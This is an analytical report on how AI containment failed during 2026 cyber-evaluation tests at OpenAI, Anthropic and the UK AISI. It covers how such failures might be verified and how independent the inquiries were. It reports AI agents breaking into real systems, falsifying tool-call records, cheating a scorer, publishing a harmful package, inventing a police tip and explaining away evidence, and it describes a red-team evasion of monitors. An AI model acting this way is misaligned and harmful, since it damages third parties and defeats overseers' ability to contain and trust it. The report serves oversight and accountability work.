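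Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The checker took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the software. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python, the language the program runs in. In trials that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version allowed only the permitted ones.

The result is much stronger than 3/n, but it covers only the verified layer, and a tester wants to know about the whole enclosure. To extend the result to the enclosure, Moon and Varshney assume that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through that layer, which they call effect exclusivity. The proof can't establish this assumption. If someone leaves a network connection open beside the layer, the agent can bypass the layer even though the theorem remains true.

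The proof also does not cover the operating system, the hardware, the Python software that runs the program, or information that leaks through timing. Moon and Varshney point to Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They therefore recommend adding an ordinary sandbox to limit the damage from faults in the layers below the program. Engineers can extend proofs to some of those layers. The developers of seL4, a very small operating-system core, proved its code correct, but that proof also excludes hardware faults, so at some level a certifier has to rely on inspection and testing.

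A proof can also be correct without showing that the policy forbids anything. Moon and Varshney used AI models to write the formal descriptions, and in one experiment the models left blank a field that the policy was supposed to check, so the condition was always true. The description still passed every automatic quality check, and Dafny accepted it. A certifier therefore has to read the policy and work out what it would forbid, not just rely on the checker's approval.

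This method is hard to apply to hacking tests. The agent needs a command line, which accepts any command, and Moon and Varshney warn that exposing one reduces the guarantee to whatever the command line itself can guarantee. A tester could leave the command line unrestricted inside the test network and verify only the exit, for example a gateway that can only deliver packages from a fixed list. The list of actions at the exit would then be short enough for a proof, but the guarantee would still depend on the walls that force all traffic through the gateway, which are unproved.

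### Proving what actually ran

Even a perfect proof is useless if the tester runs different software from what was verified. Hardware attestation lets an outsider check which software a machine loaded. A chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the software can't read, and the outsider compares it with the approved version's fingerprint. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related use, in which servers must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data.

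Attestation shows that the machine loaded the expected software, but not that the software is free of flaws. A fingerprint taken at start-up also reveals little about what an intruder does later, and it covers only what the designers included. If it leaves out the firewall settings, an isolated machine and one connected to the internet can have the same fingerprint.

Cryptographers are also working on ways to prove which model produced a given output. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve, in which a provider first commits to a particular model and then proves that each response came from it. The system uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly. A checker can verify the proof without seeing the model's secret weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

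Checking such a proof now takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the proof for one request to a Meta model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 19 megabytes, and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of producing a proof at 70 to 95 times. The system is a research prototype, and it needs the provider's cooperation.

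A hacking run can involve thousands of model responses, so proving all of them would be infeasible for most tests. An evaluator could instead ask for proofs of a random 1% after the developer has committed to the full transcript. With FlashProve's current overhead, that would add roughly 70 to 95% to the computing time. The check would reliably catch only large-scale alteration. By the rule of three, about 300 responses would have to be altered for the evaluator to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

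Other methods need less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) look for a lighter kind of proof because they consider existing systems to require too much computation to be practical. An evaluator with access to the model could also rerun a sample of logged responses on a trusted machine and compare the results. Small numerical differences between machines can keep even an honest rerun from matching exactly, so the evaluator has to decide how much difference to accept. A trusted system still has to log the inputs and outputs.

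For containment, the main limitation of these methods is that they verify the model's words but not their consequences. In the transcript where a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", a proof of inference would have confirmed that the model wrote the command and that it produced its next response after receiving that answer. The proof would not have covered what the machine did in between. If someone later edited the text that the model had read or written, the proof would no longer match, so the edit would be detected. A missing run would not be detected unless somebody had counted the runs independently.

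### What each method would have caught in 2026

The table applies the methods to the main incident in each case. Of these methods, only transcripts were used in those tests, so the entries for the others are judgements about how they would have performed.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript review | The attack, although some entries were false | All the known incidents, up to seven months late | The forbidden actions |
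| Network record held outside | Traffic from the package service to Hugging Face, if someone checked destinations | The first outside connection | The connections, but not which ones were forbidden |
| Formal proof of the boundary | The way out, if the proof covered the package service | Nothing directly; checking its assumption would have exposed the open connection | Nothing, since the policy allowed internet use |
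| Hardware attestation | Nothing, since the genuine software had the flaw | The open connection, if the fingerprint covered network settings | Nothing, since the set-up was as intended |
| Provable inference | Later edits to a transcript, but not falsified tool calls | Nothing | Nothing |

The Anthropic failure was the easiest to detect. The test was supposed to be offline, so any outside connection would have proved that containment had failed. An outsider could have checked this without understanding hacking or reading any transcripts. The cryptographic methods would have added little, because nobody disputes which model acted or what it wrote.

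At OpenAI, the package service had a legitimate reason to contact the internet, so an outside observer would have needed a list of permitted destinations. A formal proof would have had to cover a large commercial product with a flaw that nobody knew about. Moon and Varshney's example has four kinds of action, and they leave it to future work to show that their method can handle dozens. Replacing the package service with a much smaller gateway would probably be easier than verifying the service.

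AISI's test allowed the agents to connect to GitHub. Some of these connections were containment failures because of their content, such as the messages that fake identities sent to the maintainer. Moon and Varshney exclude deception from what their method can prove, because recognising it means interpreting what the agent wrote. AISI could have set a narrower rule that a machine can check, such as allowing downloads and blocking all posts. If posting is allowed, a person or another model has to read and judge the messages, so the calculation again depends on the fraction r.

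## Why is the developer's own assurance not enough?

When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were tested, each company's own employees were the first to search the records for breaches. If they find nothing and the company announces that the test was contained, the company is certifying itself. That claim can be wrong because the developer doesn't know what its model did, misinterprets what it knows, or has reasons to prefer a more reassuring interpretation. Anthropic's own 2026 publications documented both ignorance and misinterpretation, but the evidence about motive is weaker.

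### Not knowing

On July 20, the day before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic could have said in good faith that its hacking tests were contained. That would have been false, because one of its models had taken over a stranger's machine in January and more break-ins followed from April. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI reported its own incident.

A developer can work hard on security and still overlook the place where containment fails. Anthropic describes a company-wide effort that began in early April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", which is where containment failed.

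Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes further cases in which Claude models ran commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of their own web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

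Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of these cases came out of the review that had begun in July. Anthropic first searched its hacking tests, then other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests where it had access on purpose. It looked for severe incidents first and for milder ones only afterwards. Its September statement that it had found no other cases of similar severity therefore did not rule out milder cases, which it had yet to look for. The review was still going on when the October report came out.

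The best-documented case happened on July 18. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One was a Philadelphia police page for submitting tips about an unsolved murder. The model invented an eyewitness account and submitted it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police, who had known nothing about it.

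Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia tip had little impact because a spam filter caught it before it reached investigators. Anthropic did nothing to stop it, and with a different filter a detective might have spent days on an invented witness.

Readers also can't check how common such cases are. As Rijo points out, the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, and it contains no independent verification. The Philadelphia case has some outside confirmation, because the police found the tip in their own records. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably. The monitoring blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

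### The same facts, explained twice

Anthropic changed its explanation of the break-ins within six weeks. On July 30 it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By August 31 it blamed both operational security and two faults in the models. On September 9 it described those faults as biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (continuing with a task even when this could cause harm).

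| | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | An open connection and a misleading prompt | The same, plus biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Mythos 5 | Believed it was in a simulation | Explained away strong evidence that it was not, and may not have been entirely sincere |
| Opus 4.7 | Took the real company to be part of the exercise | Recklessly attacked a company it knew was real, almost without asking whether it was allowed to |
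| Research model | Stopped when it saw that its target was real, a reason for cautious optimism | May have stopped by luck |

In July Anthropic relied mainly on what the models wrote in their reasoning. In September it admitted it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had replayed the transcripts with altered evidence and had copies of Mythos 5 judge each result on its own.

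In another experiment, researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the harmful package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. That fell to about 15% by its 250th action and to near zero by the time it published the package, at around its 1,400th. Meanwhile, the model had been collecting more evidence that the internet was real, so if it had been following the evidence, it should have acknowledged the possibility more often.

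When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

These results make the September account more convincing than the July one, but they don't settle what the model believed. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. The wording of a question changed the model's answers, and other AI models did most of the grading. Researchers have more experience interpreting a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, so Anthropic still trusts these more than replays or internal activity. But they are the model's own reports about itself, the kind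 of evidence that misled Anthropic in July.

The July post already contained much of the evidence against the July explanation. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could open an account, and that a person in its place would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real in all four runs and carried on. The company had the important facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them. To catch the mistake, an outside reviewer would have had to judge the conclusion as well as check the facts.

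Staff are useful because they know the system well, but they have also seen many false alarms and can mistake a real warning for another one. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after a genuine alert. At Anthropic, some human reviewers dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Reasons to prefer the comfortable reading

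A bad test result can delay a release, and a developer's competitors may not wait. Anthropic describes "race-to-the-bottom dynamics" in the industry and wants a coordinated, verifiable way for companies to slow down. It has also reported that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. When it paused to review those in use, it flagged more than 10% for problems.

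Liability also gives a developer reason to be careful about what it admits. If its model broke into someone's servers, the victim's lawyers can read its explanation of how that happened. Attributing the break-in to a misunderstanding with a contractor spreads the blame, while attributing it to the model's character puts the blame on the developer and raises doubts about the product. However, Anthropic wrote in July that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

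The developer also decides what everyone else sees. In seven runs, a model broke into real systems, but the September assessment came with the transcript of only one. Anthropic had said it was withholding the other six to protect the organisations affected. For the October cases it withheld the organisations' names, partly because they had asked it to. Both decisions are reasonable, but outsiders disputing Anthropic's reading of the other six runs have to work from its summaries.

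None of this proves that self-interest shaped the July account. Its two main errors, putting too much blame on the set-up and taking too much comfort from the newest model's decision to stop, did favour the company. But Anthropic was in a hurry to disclose, and haste could explain both. The missed January incident isn't evidence of motive either, because any incomplete search can only undercount incidents. The error that Anthropic corrected a day after the September assessment had made its model look worse than it was.

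A company set on protecting itself would hardly have published the September assessment. Still, people who rely on a certificate shouldn't have to work out whether a particular company put protecting itself ahead of reporting accurately, and they usually won't have a second account to compare with the company's.

### What the companies have promised

Developers could make up for some of this by committing in advance to independent checks, but few had done so as of December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't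 fully explain the low scores.

The typical company fell furthest short of the best practice in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. There was little independent oversight, even inside the companies. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

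The law may even encourage developers to make vague promises. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A promise to consider an outside check is much harder to break than a promise to get one before every test.

The study is only indirect evidence about tests like those of July 2026. It uses "containment" to mean security measures that stop someone from stealing a model or stop the model from copying itself out, so a company could score well without checking whether a hacking test is offline. The scores also measure what companies wrote down rather than what they did. Anthropic scored highest of the twelve but was still relying on a single layer of defence in its hacking tests.

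The scores predate the incidents, and companies revise their policies. Anthropic's August conditions for outside testers are more specific than the language Stelling and colleagues criticised, since they require a check of the network isolation before every evaluation. But they leave that check to whoever is running the test.

### What only the developer could do

The developer's best defence is that nobody else could have discovered most of this. The September experiments required running unreleased or restricted models without their safeguards, restarting them partway through a transcript and reading their internal activity. Outsiders can do such work only if the company gives them access, which embedding evaluators is meant to provide.

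The public also could not have relied on the victims to complain. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the break-ins, and the Philadelphia police had not noticed the tip. If Anthropic had kept quiet, these cases might never have come to light. It deserves credit for reporting them and for replacing a flattering explanation with a less flattering one. It had also accepted delays to its own work before anyone outside was asking. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month.

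Outside pressure improved even Anthropic's own searches. Anthropic found the January incident while assembling transcripts for METR, so preparing for an outside review exposed a gap before METR had started work. OpenAI learned from Irregular that its models had attacked a real website.

### Outsiders who run the test

Having an outside organisation run the test doesn't solve the problem, and it can add a new one. Anthropic attributes the open connection in Irregular's tests to a misunderstanding. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gives a somewhat different account from an unnamed source, who said that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run. Whichever account is right,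 the error arose between two organisations, each of which could assume the other had checked.

AISI is more independent of the developers than Irregular is, since it is part of a government and has no commercial reason to please them. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in AISI's test, through a connection AISI had opened on purpose. AISI then investigated its own test and published an account of what went wrong, much as Anthropic had done.

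Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) re-examined that case. It came out on October 23 together with an independent report on AISI's website. The two organisations have different reasons to be biased, since a developer might prefer to blame the open connection and a tester might prefer to blame the model. The points on which they agree are therefore more credible than either account alone. A certifier would need to be similarly independent of whoever built and ran the test, even if that was a government institute.

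## What could outside investigators establish at OpenAI, and on what terms?

On July 29, 2026, nine days after OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, it agreed to let outsiders examine what the agents had done. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, who worked under contract to METR. They published their report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Their investigation is the fullest outside inquiry so far into a containment failure. They learned a great deal about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but their agreement with OpenAI did not let them assess whether OpenAI's containment could be trusted afterwards.

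### What METR wanted and what it got

One day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what such an inquiry needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough inquiry, METR suggested experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner.

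The OpenAI inquiry was of the narrower kind. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from June 26 to July 13. It told METR that it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the package service that day, and July 13 because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. METR's agreement did not allow it to check whether a model had gained that access earlier.

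The agreement listed seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. METR answered that the test did contribute, because an estimated 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The question was reasonable, though a developer may find it easier to accept flaws in a test than flaws in how it trained its model.

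Three topics from METR's July 28 proposal were left out: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. All three bear on whether OpenAI's next model might do the same. There was reason to ask about a pattern, since METR had already documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder notes.

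The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they relied on OpenAI to retrieve the data they requested. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts and about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it.

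METR could only read records of what OpenAI's research model had written and done. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out replays like those that later changed Anthropic's account of its own incidents.

### Money and redactions

OpenAI did not pay for the inquiry, in line with METR's usual policy, but it gave the investigators free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they needed to read the transcripts. METR estimates that they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute.

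METR is funded by donations and used the free model access for the investigation, so the access was not ordinary income. A donor could in principle have covered the $400,000. But OpenAI's cyber classifiers initially interfered with the analysis, and only OpenAI could provide a version of its model without them. The investigators therefore depended on OpenAI for a main research tool as well as for the evidence.

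OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used, and details about how often the agents' containers reset. METR notes under one graph of these resets that it may have rounded the counts in a way it is "intentionally not describing".

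METR states that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but it had seen the material and being wrong could have damaged its reputation. The redactions therefore seem to have withheld mainly details rather than findings.

OpenAI also influenced the report in ways that redaction marks wouldn't show. It returned comments or redactions on four occasions in August. In response, METR corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The investigators did much of this writing away from OpenAI's offices and could not go back and check everything. For example, they could not confirm whether one agent had run an experiment that would have ruined its own chance of passing.

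### What the second and third visits added

The plan was for a single two-day visit. The investigators began that visit with a partial reconstruction of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts, but the full message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

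On August 3, METR proposed a broader set of data, but offered to proceed without it if the report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, which was faster, and invited the investigators back to ask about the data they already had. On their second visit, on August 5 and 6, the investigators decoded many of the files on the message board and began matching messages to the agents that had sent them.

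The investigators tried to match 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack to their transcripts, but could find the sender of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a more complete set and invited the investigators back again.

For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI chose transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The earlier transcripts had been selected for signs of particular steps in the break-in. With the new set, the investigators could see who had written and read each message, and they corrected some of their mistakes. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the cheating. They also discovered the falsified tool calls,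 which they had missed in their earlier search for deception. If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, the public might not have learned from it that agents had altered the record.

OpenAI deserves credit for finding that its first selection was inadequate and supplying a better one. But nothing in the agreed two-day visit required it to do so, and METR had already said it was willing to publish without the extra data.

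OpenAI first said that the agents' motive was to steal solutions. The finished report changed the public account of their motive to learning how the scorer worked, but METR's evidence is less clear-cut than this conclusion. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The classifying agents judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. They identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these judgements carefully. OpenAI's first explanation was therefore incomplete but not baseless.

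The inquiry also found that no agent in its transcripts had tried to warn a person about the attack, though between three and six had considered reporting what they saw. This matters to anyone who hopes that some agents would report others.

METR does not know why a large share of the agents in the attack stopped at the same time, around the start of July 12. A safeguard, a crash or an ordinary time limit could each explain it, but only a safeguard would be evidence in favour of OpenAI's containment.

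### What nobody asked METR to check

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. A certificate of containment would have to cover all of these, so METR's report cannot serve as one. It doesn't confirm that the damage was limited to what OpenAI found, or that the repaired environment would contain a model.

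The choice of dates narrowed the inquiry further. It left out most of the early warning signs, including the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, as well as July 19, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's technical report describes a second unreleased model, active that day in a separate test, that regained administrator access to the package service by using material that earlier agents had left behind. This model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model at the time, but had different later training.

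That episode is relevant to whether the trouble came from one unusually persistent research model or was more widespread. Others had already done the hard part for the second model, so its behaviour doesn't show that it would have broken in by itself. An outside investigator could have examined how it reasoned about using what it found, but the agreed period had ended six days earlier.

The clean-up was also out of scope. According to OpenAI, in the first hours of July 20 its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. To confirm that OpenAI had fully recovered, an outsider would have to look for more such accounts and for any stolen credentials that still worked. An outsider would also have to check OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report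 before publication, and according to Greenblatt's summary for Redwood, confirming the report's claims was out of scope.

### CrowdStrike's role

OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company whose expertise is closer to the questions that METR had to leave out. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as an external adviser that helped validate key findings and identify changes to OpenAI's technology, policies and procedures. OpenAI also lists it among the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers.

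After a break-in, companies often hire investigators through their lawyers, partly because it can make the findings easier to keep confidential if somebody sues. The investigators may get excellent access and may tell the company things it doesn't want to hear. But they work for the company, which usually decides how much of their work to publish.

CrowdStrike's involvement makes serious technical errors in OpenAI's account less likely. But readers can't tell which findings CrowdStrike tested, because "key findings" could include the extent of the compromise or only the route the agents took. METR could publish but could not examine the security questions. CrowdStrike had the relevant skills, but it was advising OpenAI and its lawyers.

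### Was it an independent inquiry?

Some readers of METR's report argued that it was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to only seven questions, supplied the data and could redact the result. If OpenAI disliked the findings, it could refuse access after the next incident. Critics also objected that three people had far too little time and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. If that model had been inclined to protect other agents, the method could have failed unnoticed.

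One proposed alternative was an investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The NTSB doesn't need an invitation from the airline or manufacturer, can demand records and testimony, and decides what to investigate and publish. Critics suggested that the law should require AI companies to accept similar terms after sufficiently serious incidents if they would not do so voluntarily.

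The NTSB also works with the companies it investigates. Manufacturers' engineers take part in its fact-finding because they know the aircraft best, much as OpenAI's researchers explained their data to METR. The important difference is that a manufacturer cannot end the inquiry or put the cause of the crash out of scope. The NTSB's final reports often take a year or more, so METR's work is closer to the preliminary report that the NTSB usually issues within about a month, although the NTSB follows that report with a full investigation.

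METR had already addressed part of this criticism in its report. It argued that bringing in independent researchers early was very valuable because OpenAI was still working out what had happened. It also worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. METR says this concern affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

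This was candid, but it also supports the critics, because METR acknowledges that it took the next invitation into account. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been different. The consideration probably affected tone and emphasis more than facts, since the report includes much that embarrasses OpenAI, including how little the company's own tests had isolated the agents from one another.

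METR's argument is strongest if the realistic alternative was no outside inquiry. Without this inquiry, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the agents' motives and might not have known about the falsified records. The argument is weaker as a defence of the terms, because OpenAI could have allowed questions about its safeguards while still redacting security details. A legal duty to admit investigators would also remove the worry about discouraging companies from inviting them.

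The limits on scope seem to have mattered more than OpenAI's right to redact, which received much of the criticism. If OpenAI had given up that right, METR could have published more quotations and technical detail, but it still could not have assessed the safeguards. If METR had been allowed to inspect the safeguards, it might have been able to tell the public whether they were adequate, even with the redaction right in place.

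Even with legal powers, investigators could not settle every question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes in a personal capacity that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. She argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Her objection applies most to claims about a model's motives. An investigator with access to the network could determine, without any new science of AI, whether a test machine could reach the internet.

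### The Anthropic and AISI incidents

In September, Anthropic announced a longer inquiry, in which METR would investigate the four incidents where Claude models broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

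| What METR wanted in July | What it had at OpenAI | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to run the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; not the main model | Not specified |
| Complete transcripts | Most of the relevant ones, by the third visit | Wide access, including outside the incident dates |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth | Staff may share confidential information |
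| Search of training data | Causes in training out of scope | Not specified |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable |

These terms address the short time and narrow range of dates that limited the investigation at OpenAI. They also suggest that METR's report on OpenAI did not deter the next company, Anthropic, although Anthropic was under pressure of its own by then. The announcement describes the investigation as covering the incidents, so it is unclear how far METR may examine the test environment and Anthropic's repairs. An inquiry confined to the models' behaviour would have the same central limit as the one at OpenAI, however long it lasted.

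METR does not appear to have published its findings on the Anthropic incidents by December 5, 2026, when its front page featured the OpenAI investigation but no corresponding report on Anthropic's. It did publish two other assessments of Anthropic that autumn, but neither is an investigation of the break-ins. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

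METR also appears not to have reviewed AISI's July incident. Its agreement with Anthropic does not cover the incident, and the company later assessed those transcripts itself.

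## Are evaluators who work inside the companies independent enough?

METR began investigating at OpenAI after the incident had already caused damage, and OpenAI set the dates and agreed to only some of the questions. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies without waiting for an incident. These embedded evaluators see much more than outsiders used to, but they still depend on the developer for access, and the developer can remove evidence from their reports.

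### Why a final test comes too late

Outside evaluators used to get access to a model for a short time before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and those for GPT-5 included hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-release testing is not an adequate way to manage the risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released.

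Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case in more detail. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, the model might sabotage the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. The results of a final test can also be misleading if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

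The Hugging Face incident fits this argument well. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that took most of the actions, so no pre-release test would have covered it. Agents were already using a message board during training in May, and in June the on-call staff let a run continue after a real alarm. An evaluator testing only the finished model could not have discovered either fact. Apollo had an interest in making the argument, because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator and announced an agreement with OpenAI seven weeks later. But anyone can check its example against OpenAI's report.

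### A pilot at four companies

Earlier in the year, METR had tried assessing whole companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so that the timing would not depend on companies' releases.

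METR's main conclusion, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, was that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "minimal rogue deployment", in which a model runs without permission and pursues its own goals.

In the work most relevant to containment, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) reports that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks a current model would find the same attack very hard because it has to do much of its planning in writing that monitors can read. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses in a similar exercise at OpenAI.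 Both exercises required access to the companies' internal systems.

The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the May report, although backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, states that they had no editorial control. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary, adds that any company could have left silently, and METR would have treated it as if it had never taken part. If that is right, readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked its private results and left.

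### What each evaluator has agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to that description. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that METR's team had started work. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

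Anthropic's other evaluators, who include the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Investing that much alongside Anthropic would give Accenture a strong commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developer it evaluates.

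On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies their internal workings). Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles also include time to fix the problems assessors find before publication. That is reasonable for an open security hole, but the public may learn of a problem only after the company can say it is fixed.

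| Evaluator | Access | Scope | Funding | Redactions and delays | Power to stop a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; nearly the same tools as Anthropic's risk team | Risk assessments | Donations, plus free use of models | Anthropic can redact but not veto | None announced |
| SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic | Less than METR | Accenture: models, alignment and safeguards | Accenture and Anthropic are both investing | More limited right to publish | None announced |
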